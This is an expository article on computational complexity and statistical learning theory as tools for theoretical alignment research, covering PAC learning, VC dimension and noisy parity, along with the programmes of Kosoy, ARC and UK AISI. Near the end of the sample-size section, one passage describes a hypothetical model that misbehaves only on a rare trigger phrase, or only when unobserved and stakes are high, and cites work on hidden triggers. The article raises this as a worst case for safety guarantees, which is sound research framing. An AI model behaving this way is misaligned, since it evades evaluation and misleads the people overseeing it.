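# Computational complexity and statistical learning theory as background for alignment theory

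## What do complexity theory and learning theory study, and who in alignment uses them?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many steps, how much memory, and how much randomness are needed to solve a problem. Statistical learning theory studies how much data a learner needs before its guesses about unseen cases become reliable. Neither field grew out of concern about AI safety.

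AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A small part of the alignment community works on this by proving theorems rather than running experiments on existing models, and these researchers borrow heavily from complexity theory and learning theory. A real agent and whoever supervises it both have limited time to think and limited experience to learn from, so a theory without those limits describes agents that nobody can build.

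### Problems, steps and certificates

A computational problem, in the technical sense, is an infinite family of questions that all have the same form. Satisfiability is the standard example. An input is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. Take

(p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r).

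Three variables allow eight assignments, and exactly two of them work. Either p and r are true and q is false, or p and r are false and q is true. Problems with yes-or-no answers are called decision problems. An algorithm solves one only if it gets every input right. The usual measure of its speed is the number of steps it takes on the slowest input of each length n, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains.

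A person can check every case by hand when there are three variables, but 100 variables give 2^100 cases, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine testing a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. At the same speed, a method that took n^3 steps would finish in a thousandth of a second for n = 100. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length, and P is the class of decision problems that have such an algorithm.

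Complexity theory uses polynomial time as a formal stand-in for "feasible". In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) concedes that an algorithm with 1.00000001^n steps would in practice beat one with n^10000. He defends the criterion partly because it is convenient. Whether a problem takes polynomial or exponential time hardly ever depends on the details of the machine, and a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time. He also argues from experience that the polynomial-time algorithms people find are mostly practical, while the exponential-time ones mostly are not.

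Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability, but a proposed assignment can be checked in one pass through the formula. NP is the class of decision problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate (here, the satisfying assignment) that a polynomial-time checker can confirm. Whether P equals NP is the question of whether every such problem can also be solved in polynomial time. Kurt Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, quoted by Aaronson, when he asked how fast a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Gödel wrote that if this took close to n steps, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

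The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which the answer no has a short certificate. The question "is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment certifies the answer no. Adding the clauses (not p or q) and (p or not q) to the formula above makes it unsatisfiable. With three variables, one can prove this by checking that all eight assignments fail. With a hundred variables, there are far too many assignments to check, and nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for unsatisfiable formulas in general. Most theorists believe that the unsatisfiability question is outside NP.

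PSPACE contains every problem that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Its typical problem turns satisfiability into a game in which two players take turns setting the variables. The Verifier tries to make the formula true, and the Falsifier tries to make it false. Suppose the Verifier sets p, the Falsifier sets q, and then the Verifier sets r. If the Verifier makes p true, the Falsifier makes q true. The second clause is then true only if r is true, but the third is true only if r is false. If the Verifier makes p false, the Falsifier makes q false, and the first clause fails. So the Falsifier can always win, even though the formula is satisfiable. When the Verifier does have a winning strategy, it must include a reply to every countermove, so it isn't a short certificate either.

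Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. For example, the formula above can be translated into a drawing with a dot for each of the six entries in its clauses. A line joins two dots if they are in the same clause or contradict each other, as p and "not p" do. The formula is satisfiable exactly when one can pick three dots, one for each clause, with no line between any two of them. The drawing is a ring of six dots, which has exactly two such picks (every second dot, starting from either of two neighbours), and these correspond to the two satisfying assignments. The same translation works for any formula made of clauses like these, so a fast method for picking unconnected dots would also give a fast method for satisfiability.

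A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that satisfiability is NP-hard. For any problem with an efficient checker, one can write a formula that describes the checker's run and is satisfiable exactly when the checker accepts some certificate. To prove a new problem NP-hard, it is now enough to reduce satisfiability to it. The direction is easy to get backwards, but a reduction from the new problem to satisfiability would show only that the new problem is no harder than satisfiability.

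### Hard inputs and unproved assumptions

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the most difficult inputs of each length, and doesn't indicate how common those inputs are. The formula above is easy because a polynomial-time method exists whenever no clause has more than two entries. The problem becomes NP-hard when clauses can have three. Average-case complexity concerns inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a problem can be NP-hard even if a simple method solves nearly every input from that distribution.

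The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, warns in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that a safety argument about average behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. A guarantee against an adversary therefore has to cover the worst case. But proving that a task is NP-hard doesn't show that it is impossible in practice, because the cases that actually come up may still be easy.

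Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, and one-way functions are the simplest way to formalize that need. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but every polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a randomly chosen x has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. Multiplication is the familiar candidate. Multiplying two 200-digit primes by the school method takes about 40,000 single-digit multiplications. Their product has about 400 digits, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no factoring method that people can now run works on numbers of roughly that size. A sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer, however, could factor in polynomial time.

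It is only a candidate because nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Much of complexity theory similarly rests on unproved assumptions. P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both of those lie inside PSPACE. Theorists have proved that P differs from the class of problems solvable in exponential time, but not that it differs from PSPACE, so all four classes could still be equal. Hardly anyone believes they are, and Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP differ.

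A claim that some task has no efficient algorithm therefore usually carries a condition, and these conditions vary in strength. "Unless P equals NP" is about the mildest. The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption. If P equalled NP, a fast search for certificates would also find the hidden x, so no function could be one-way, but nobody knows whether one-way functions must exist if P and NP differ. The hardness of a particular task, such as factoring, is a stronger assumption still.

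### Learners and agents

The example formula can also illustrate a learning problem. Suppose a learner cannot see the formula and gets only examples, which are assignments of truth values drawn from some probability distribution and labeled with the formula's value. The learner chooses a rule from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new assignment drawn from the same distribution. PAC learning, the standard notion of success, requires this error to be small with high probability.

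Error depends on both the rule and the distribution of inputs. If all eight assignments are equally likely, the rule "always false" is wrong on two of them, an error of 25 per cent. If the distribution only produces assignments in which p and q agree, the same rule has no error, and a learner trained on that distribution gets no evidence that the rule fails elsewhere. UK AISI bases part of its agenda on this problem. Infinitely many functions can match a training set and differ elsewhere, so a model's behaviour on new kinds of input depends on which of them the training method favours.

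The hypothesis class matters just as much. There are 256 ways to label eight assignments. A learner that allows all 256 and has seen seven of the labels is left with two rules that disagree about the eighth assignment, so the seven examples give no information about its label. A learner that allows only the six rules "this variable is true" and "this variable is false" will settle quickly, but none of its rules matches the hidden formula. Searching a large class for the rule that best fits the data is itself a computational problem, possibly an NP-hard one, so both theories apply to it.

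Unlike the learner described so far, which only observes, an agent also acts. At each step it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. The simplest serious model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent can see the current state.

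A robot has a battery that is either charged or flat. When charged, the robot can work fast, which earns 1 per step but flattens the battery with probability 0.2, or work slowly, which earns 0.7 per step and never flattens it. When flat, it must spend one step recharging and earns nothing. Fast work lasts five steps on average before each recharge, so it earns 5/6 per step, or about 0.83, which is more than slow work earns. With a weaker battery that goes flat with probability 0.5, fast work earns only 2/3 per step, so slow work is better.

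A robot that does not know which battery it has needs a prior, a probability distribution over the candidate environments before it has seen anything. If it gives each battery probability one half, then works fast once and the battery goes flat, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the weak battery to 5/7. If it always worked slowly instead, it would never find out which battery it has. With the good battery, it would then earn about 133 fewer units of reward over a thousand steps than the best policy, a shortfall that learning theorists call regret. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward under the prior, and it has to account for how what the agent learns from an action can increase later reward. One can work out this policy by hand for two states and two hypotheses, but even approximating it may take too much computation for environments rich enough to resemble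 the real one.

### The people who use these theories

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical theory of agents and their beliefs, goals and decisions, as a basis for making AI systems safe. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, includes the subject in its theory track because, in its view, experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems. The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run.

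Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda, makes the fullest case for using learning theory and complexity theory in alignment research. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that a mathematical theory would let researchers build models in which they can prove that a given AI design is aligned, or at least reach well-supported conjectures, much as cryptographers do for their protocols. She thinks experiments cannot replace such a theory, because without one nobody can be confident that results carry over to new scales and architectures. She does not claim that a proof would be enough, since a provably secure protocol will not help someone who uses their birthday as a password, and somebody would still have to check that the proof's assumptions hold in the real system.

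In Kosoy's account of knowledge, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. The theorems of learning theory then bear on which facts an agent can learn and how much experience it needs. If a safety plan depends on an AI system learning what people value, it would help to know beforehand whether the available data could ever be enough. Complexity theory is relevant because real agents compute under tight limits, so an optimal policy that takes exponential time to find doesn't predict what they will do. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution but much less sure that it will do so in time.

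Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), is small. In her funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she reports that it consists of herself and Alex Appel and spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The group studies how learners can exploit the fact that the world's regularities are built out of simpler ones, agents that reason about their own computations, and situations where several agents have to model one another.

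Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she uses with the researchers she mentors, shows what the programme borrows from each field. Most of the list is about learning, especially learning by acting. For complexity theory it has one main textbook, by Oded Goldreich, with emphasis on chapters 1, 2, 5 and 10, which cover the basic definitions, P and NP, memory-bounded computation, and approximation and average-case complexity. The works on learning include Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook on machine learning theory (all of part I, plus chapter 21, on learning from data that arrive one item at a time), Kearns and Vazirani's *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (especially chapter 8, where the learner runs experiments on an unknown machine), Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, and several research papers on reinforcement learning, the study of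 agents that learn from reward. Kosoy warns that she has not read every entry cover to cover and that some may not be the best source on their topic.

Paul Christiano, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, has given a ranking similar to Kosoy's. When he was setting up a new research centre, a reader asked him which part of theoretical computer science he expected to be most useful for alignment, and he named learning theory. He thought that designing and analysing algorithms was good practice in almost any area, particularly in cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory, but that it offered much less for the effort. This was a quick answer and reflects only one person's view.

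This work centred on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose researchers look for formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. They reject a proposed method once they can describe a plausible way it would eventually fail, which is close to worst-case analysis, but their current technical work starts from the average case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the attempt to estimate a network's average output from its weights, with less computation than running it on random inputs would take. The accuracy target is averaged over random choices of the weights. The eventual aim is to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically without waiting for it to do so. Christiano has recently returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

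Unlike both, UK AISI mostly pays other people to do the research. Its agenda in *Computational Complexity Theory* centres on oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The institute wants to know when such arrangements settle into desirable behaviour, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can get. Its learning theory agenda covers how training shapes a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those it has seen. The money comes through a fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The fund then stood at about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI counted more than 800 applications, and the winning projects extend well beyond these two fields, into economics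 for example.

The three programmes overlap. UK AISI's complexity agenda includes an open problem from work by Christiano and colleagues on hidden triggers in trained models, and its learning agenda includes one that builds on Kosoy's work. The second problem is to find a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows both Bayes-optimal planning and the calculation of regret in time polynomial in the length of the hypotheses' descriptions. The institute says it posed this problem because it wants guarantees for agents that could run on the largest hardware now in use.

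## How many examples does a learner need?

The standard theory of learning from examples goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who wanted to know what a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) defined learning as working out a program that recognizes a concept, without anyone having written that program. His learner receives random positive examples of the concept from a probability distribution it doesn't know. It may also have an oracle, a routine for checking whether a case falls under the concept.

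Under the definition, a class of concepts is learnable if a single algorithm works for every concept in the class and every distribution of examples. For any number h the user picks, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, find a program that never accepts a case it should reject and that wrongly rejects positive examples with probability at most 1/h. Its running time must be polynomial in h, the number of variables and the size of the hidden program.

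One class that Valiant proved learnable without an oracle consists of formulas whose clauses have at most some fixed number of entries. The formula used earlier, (p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r), belongs to this class with a limit of two. The learner starts with every possible clause of one or two entries and crosses out any clause that a positive example makes false. Suppose the first example has p and r true and q false. The clauses "p", "not q" and "r" all survive, so the learner's formula accepts only this assignment. The next example is the other satisfying assignment, with q true and p and r false. The learner crosses out all the remaining one-entry clauses and keeps six two-entry clauses, which are all true together on exactly the two satisfying assignments.

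The learner never crosses out a clause of the hidden formula, because every positive example satisfies all of them. Its guess may therefore reject assignments that satisfy the formula, but it never accepts ones that don't. If the second assignment is so rare that it hasn't appeared after many examples, wrongly rejecting it adds little to the error.

Textbooks now define PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning by a rearranged version of this. The learner gets positive and negative labeled examples, and its rule may err in either direction. Two numbers replace h, a change Valiant said would be more precise. The first, ε, is the error one will tolerate, and the second, δ, is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm such that, for every ε and δ, some number m of examples is enough for it to output a rule with error at most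 ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same m must work for every distribution and for every rule in the class that might be the true one. The smallest such m is the sample complexity. This version often leaves out Valiant's limit on running time, and a class that needs few examples can still need a lot of computation.

### Counting the rules in a finite class

For a finite class H, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples. Suppose the m examples are independent draws from one distribution and some rule in H labels every case correctly (the realizable case). The learner may output any rule in H that fits all m examples.

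Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner can fail only if at least one bad rule fits the whole sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the learner fails with probability at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

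m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A class of 2^100 rules, as many as 100 bits can describe, has ln|H| of about 69.3. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, then ln(1/δ) is about 6.9, so 7,623 examples are enough. A particular rule with an error of 1 per cent fits that many examples with probability about 5 × 10^−34. The class has about 1.3 × 10^30 rules, and multiplying the two numbers gives a little under one in a thousand.

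The bound depends on the class's size only through its logarithm. Doubling the class adds about 69 examples, and lowering δ to one in a million adds about 690, whereas halving ε doubles the total. With 100 variables there are 20,000 clauses of one or two entries, and so at most 2^20,000 formulas of the kind above. By the bound, about 1.4 million examples are enough to learn any of them, although there are 1.3 × 10^30 possible assignments.

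### When no rule in the class is right

The true rule may lie outside the class, or the labels may be so noisy that no rule fits them all. In this nonrealizable case, agnostic PAC learning requires only that the learner's error be at most ε above the lowest error in the class, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The natural method is empirical risk minimization, which chooses the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

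A single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. The learner has to tell a rule with 20 per cent error from one with 21 per cent, and that takes many more examples, because the random fluctuation in an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Hoeffding's inequality gives the exact form: for one rule, the error rate on the sample differs from the true one by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). In lecture slides titled *Probably approximately correct learning*, Kasy (2026) shows that t has to be ε/2, since the chosen rule may look better than it is by that amount while the best rule looks worse. The union bound then gives

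m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

For the same 2^100 rules, ε and δ, this comes to about 1.54 million examples, some 200 times as many as before.

*VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023), a summary for alignment researchers, gives a lower bound of the same form. So in the worst case every agnostic learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², and the square is not an artefact of the proof. This worst case arises only when even the best rule has a fairly high error rate, and fewer examples are enough when the rules being considered make few mistakes.

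An agnostic guarantee can also be nearly useless. If the hidden formula is the one above and all eight assignments are equally likely, each of the six one-variable rules from the earlier example is wrong on four of the eight. With ε = 0.01, the definition allows a learner limited to those rules an error of up to 51 per cent.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

When a class is infinite, ln|H| is infinite too, so the counting argument gives no finite bound on the number of examples needed. Such a class may still be easy to learn. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues describe a learner that must work out what "medium build" means from the heights and weights of randomly chosen men. The true rule is a rectangle on a chart of height against weight, so the class of possible rules is infinite. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that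 contains all the positive examples.

This guess always lies inside the true rectangle, so it errs only in the gap between the two. Along each side of the true rectangle, we can mark off a strip that a random example lands in with probability ε/4. If the sample contains a point in each of the four strips, the total error is at most ε. A sample of m points misses a given strip with probability at most e^(−εm/4), and the union bound only has to cover four strips instead of infinitely many rectangles. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, 3,318 examples are enough.

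VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, turns this into a general method. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labeling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

A threshold rule, which is about the simplest case, accepts every number up to some cut-off and rejects the rest. It can accept or reject a single point, depending on where the cut-off is, so the class shatters one point. It can't shatter two, because no cut-off rejects the smaller number while accepting the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. An interval rule accepts the numbers between two endpoints. Intervals can accept both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but with three points they can't accept the outer two and reject the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Rectangles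 like the one for medium build have a VC dimension of 4.

In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable quantities, but this isn't true in general. Kasy mentions a class of rules built from a sine wave whose only adjustable number is its frequency, and this class has infinite VC dimension. A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, because labeling d points in every possible way takes 2^d different rules.

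The VC dimension limits how many ways the rules in a class can label a sample. There are 2^100 ways to label 100 points on a line, but thresholds produce only 101 of them and intervals 5,051. In general, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labelings of m points when m is at least d, and this bound grows only polynomially in m. The proof can therefore apply a union bound to labelings instead of rules, but it must also compare the sample with an imaginary second sample, because error concerns points the learner hasn't seen.

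For the realizable case, Blumer and colleagues derive a sufficient sample size of

max((4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)).

For rectangles this gives about 33,100 examples, ten times as many as the four-strip argument gives. They also prove that, for all but a few trivial classes, any learner needs at least about 684 examples at this accuracy and confidence. General bounds like these are good for showing how the number of examples needed grows, but much less good for estimating the number itself.

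By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of rules with yes-or-no outputs is agnostically PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. When it is finite, empirical risk minimization always succeeds given enough data, if we ignore computation time. Learnability and finite VC dimension are both equivalent to uniform convergence, which means that, with a large enough sample and with high probability, the error rate on the sample is close to the true error for every rule in the class simultaneously, whatever the distribution. Blumer and colleagues proved, under a mild technical assumption, that finite VC dimension is also necessary and sufficient for learnability in the realizable case.

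Some classes with infinite VC dimension can still be learned, but no sample size fixed in advance is enough for the whole class. For example, the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, yet Blumer and colleagues describe a practical algorithm for it that needs more examples when the true rule has more intervals. Someone who doesn't know the number of intervals can't say in advance how many examples will be enough.

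### Why every learner needs a restriction

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out an algorithm that can learn any rule at all without a hypothesis class. For any algorithm that sees m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution that some rule labels perfectly but on which the algorithm's output has an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2026) published a computer-checked proof, *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

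The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and considers every way of labeling them. The sample covers at most m of these inputs. For any input it misses, the labelings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. The algorithm receives the same data under both labelings, so it gives the same answer and is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labelings, it is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error is at least 1/4, and for some labeling its average error over samples must be at least 1/4. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, the error under that labeling must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

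With 100 variables, an algorithm designed to handle every possible labeling could be given 2^98 examples, about 3 × 10^29, and the theorem would still apply. Restricting the same problem to clauses of at most two entries reduced the requirement to 1.4 million examples. The reduction comes entirely from the assumptions built into the learner before it receives any data.

The theorem is less gloomy than it may sound, since it lets the worst labeling be anything at all, and most labelings of 2^100 assignments are patternless. Nobody has to learn those. But the examples alone can't justify the belief that the actual rule has a pattern, or that it has the kind of pattern the learner favours. Philosophers know this as the problem of induction. The restriction can also be softer than a fixed list of rules, for example a prior that gives some rules more weight than others. Skalse suggests that a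 more informative theory would use such a prior and require success only on rules that are likely under it. (Large neural networks often do well with far fewer examples than their VC dimension would suggest.)

Kasy splits a learner's error into the error of the best rule in the class (approximation error) and the extra error of the rule the learner picks (estimation error). Enlarging the class tends to lower approximation error and raise estimation error. The theorems in this area bound the estimation error but not the approximation error, which depends on what the world is like.

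### Where the remaining errors fall

All these guarantees limit average error on the distribution that produced the training examples. Skalse points out that this assumes cases that were improbable in training are also improbable in use. Suppose the clause-deleting learner never saw the second satisfying assignment, which came up once in a thousand draws. Its formula has an error of 0.1 per cent, well within the tolerance, but the formula is wrong every time if the system later receives only that assignment. Similarly, a region that held 1 per cent of the probability in training can make up everything a deployed system encounters.

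Even without any change in the distribution, a small error rate may not be good enough. A system that makes a million decisions with an error rate of 1 per cent makes about 10,000 mistakes. Reducing the expected number of mistakes to 0.1 requires ε = 10^−7. For the class of 2^100 rules, the realizable bound is then about 760 million examples and the agnostic bound about 15 quadrillion. UK AISI's list of open problems includes the use of AI in settings where a single error could do large-scale harm.

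There are theorems for the case where the distribution changes, though they need further assumptions. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) consider a rule trained in a source domain and used in a target domain, such as a spam filter that learned from existing users' email and now serves a new user. For a hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, they prove that every rule in the class satisfies

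target error ≤ source error + D/2 + λ.

Here λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. If the new user wants to receive the newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, no rule does well in both domains and λ is large. Two rules may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the divergence D is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of rules in the class. If the source error is 1 per cent, D/2 is 5 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the target error is at most 8 per cent.

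One can estimate D without labels, from random samples of inputs from both domains, but a precise estimate takes many inputs. For a class of VC dimension 4 with δ = 0.001, the margin for sampling error adds about 37 percentage points to the bound even with 10,000 inputs from each domain. λ depends on the correct labels in the target domain, which are missing, so a user of the theorem has to assume that some rule does well in both domains.

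The theorem also gives no useful guarantee in the bad case above. Suppose the learned rule errs on a region with 1 per cent of the source probability, the target domain lies inside that region, and the class contains a perfect rule for both domains. Then λ is zero, but the learned rule and the perfect one disagree 1 per cent of the time in the source domain and always in the target. D/2 is therefore at least 0.99, and the bound on the target error is 100 per cent, which is the learned rule's actual error there.

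In the cases so far, luck or circumstances unrelated to the learner determined where the errors fell. The alignment team at UK AISI hopes to prove that, given enough resources, certain training methods produce systems that are honest in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats those failures as random draws from the data distribution, but the team points to a worse possibility, that a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur.

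The PAC bound still holds in that situation, because it limits the total probability of error regardless of why the errors fall where they do. But a small probability of error no longer implies little harm. Suppose a system misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one input in 100,000. The system's error is at most 0.001 per cent, and a random sample of 7,623 inputs has a 93 per cent chance of not containing the phrase. If failures at that rate were scattered over ordinary inputs, they might be trivial. A capable system with aims of its own could instead fail only when nobody is checking and the stakes are high.

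UK AISI presents this as the worst case to plan for, which requires the system to have both the ability and some reason to place its errors deliberately. The institute doesn't claim to have a solution. Continuing to train a system while it is in use can reduce the mismatch between training and deployment, but the guarantee is still an average, so individual errors can occur. The institute's open questions include whether similar training could work on actions a system is considering but hasn't yet taken, and whether a developer could limit what a system is able to do in the ε fraction of cases where the guarantee fails.

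## When is there enough data but not enough computing time?

The bounds on sample size apply only if the learner can find a rule that fits its examples. For a finite class, the learner can always do this by testing every rule in turn, but this is hopelessly slow with 2^100 rules. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any rule that a circuit of polynomial size can compute. Such circuits can compute more or less every rule that anyone could apply in practice, but searching for one that fits the examples takes exponential time. A statistical-computational gap exists when the data determine an answer but no efficient algorithm can extract it from them.

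### Parity with clean and noisy labels

Suppose a hidden rule selects the same bits from every 100-bit input and gives the label 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Such a rule is called a parity function. There are 2^100 of them, since each bit is either selected or not.

Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if all inputs are equally likely, a wrong parity fits m examples with probability 2^−m. By the union bound, the chance that at least one wrong parity fits 110 examples is less than one in a thousand.

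Finding the right one is also easy, because each example is an equation. In a three-bit version, let c₁ be 1 if the rule selects the first bit and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for c₂ and c₃. Suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. Counting only odd and even, so that 1 + 1 = 0, this means

c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0.

Adding the first and last equations gives c₃ = 1. Then c₂ must be 0 and c₁ must be 1, so the rule selects the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination can solve the same kind of problem for 100 bits in about a million steps.

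Now suppose that noise flips each label with probability 1/4. The right parity agrees with about 75 per cent of the labels and each wrong one with about 50 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that about 2,440 examples are enough to tell the right parity from all the others with 99.9 per cent confidence. This is only about 22 times as many examples as the learner needs without noise.

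But elimination no longer works, because it adds equations together and the errors add up too. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if η is the noise rate, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2.

With η = 1/4, this probability is 75 per cent for one label, 62.5 per cent for two and about 50.05 per cent for ten. Elimination on 100 bits typically adds about 50 equations together, so the result is better than a coin toss by less than one part in 10^15.

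Blum and colleagues found a way to keep the sums short by using far more data. Their method divides the 100 bits into four blocks of 25 and groups the examples that agree on the last block. In each group, it adds one example to each of the others, which turns their last block into zeros. Repeating this for the third and then the second block leaves examples that are each the sum of eight original ones and have 1s only in the first block.

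If the learner starts with about 134 million examples, there is roughly a 63 per cent chance that one of those left at the end has a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. The label of that example is a vote on whether the hidden rule selects the first bit. The vote is right only 50.2 per cent of the time, so the learner must repeat the procedure to collect about 1.5 million votes. In this simple form the method needs about 3 × 10^14 examples, which is 130 billion times the number needed to determine the answer.

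For n bits, the algorithm takes 2^O(n/log n) steps and about as many examples, where O(n/log n) means at most a constant times n/log n. This is a small improvement over testing every parity, which takes 2^n steps. According to Servedio, the algorithm's running time is still the best known for noisy parity at a constant noise rate. He reports a common but unproven belief that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, partly because the problem is closely related to decoding random linear codes, which researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades.

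The gap concerns how running time grows with the number of bits, and a problem with 100 bits can still be solved. One could choose 100 independent equations and solve them assuming every label is correct. This works about once in 3 × 10^12 tries. At a million steps a try, a thousand machines doing a billion steps a second would need about five weeks. With 200 bits, the same method takes about 10^25 tries.

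### When the learner must answer in a fixed form

Theorists need an unproved assumption to prove that learning is hard for every efficient algorithm. If P equalled NP, a fast search would find a rule that fits the data in practically any class, and the bounds on sample size would imply that, with enough data, the rule would probably predict new examples well. Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, assume that some problems in NP have no fast randomized algorithm, which is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ.

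A term is a list of conditions joined by "and", and a three-term formula is true when at least one of its three terms is true. One of their results is that, under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these formulas from examples if its output must also be a three-term formula.

Servedio presents a proof based on a colouring problem. The problem is to decide whether the dots in a drawing, some of them joined by lines, can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This is NP-hard. The proof turns the drawing into learning data. Each dot becomes a positive example with a 0 in that dot's position and 1s elsewhere, and each line becomes a negative example with 0s in the positions of its two ends and 1s elsewhere.

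Take four dots with lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. One can colour dots 1 and 4 red, dot 2 blue and dot 3 green. For each colour, write a term that requires a 1 at every dot of a different colour:

(x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄).

This formula fits all eight examples. Dot 4, written 1110, satisfies the red term, while the line 3–4, written 1100, satisfies none of them.

Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a colouring if each dot takes the colour of a term that accepts its example. Dots 3 and 4 can't share a term, because a term that accepts both 1101 and 1110 can't contain any condition on x₃ or x₄, so it would also accept the negative example 1100. A fast learner for three-term formulas would therefore solve the colouring problem if we drew its data at random from the list of examples and set ε so low that a single mistake on the list would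 exceed it.

The hardness disappears if the learner may use a richer form. The distributive law turns (a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f) into eight clauses joined by "and", each with one entry from every term, such as (a or c or e). So every three-term formula can be rewritten as one whose clauses have at most three entries, and Valiant's clause-deleting method learns those in polynomial time. Pitt and Valiant conclude that changing the representation can often make a difficult learning task easy.

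The richer form requires more data. With 100 variables there are at most 3^300 three-term formulas, so the counting bound gives about 34,000 examples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. For formulas built from the roughly 1.3 million clauses of up to three entries, the bound is about 91 million examples. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller. Servedio notes that a faster method for three-term formulas could still exist, but after four decades nobody has found a substantial improvement on this approach.

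Noise makes it even harder to learn a rule of a fixed form. A linear rule gives each input a weighted score and accepts it if the score reaches a cut-off. When some linear rule fits all the examples, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. When none does, finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is intractable, and Kanade (2018), in *Statistical (Supervised) Learning Theory*, says the same of most interesting classes. Servedio reports the stronger result that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear rule that is right on 51 per cent of the examples, even when some linear rule is right on 99 per cent.

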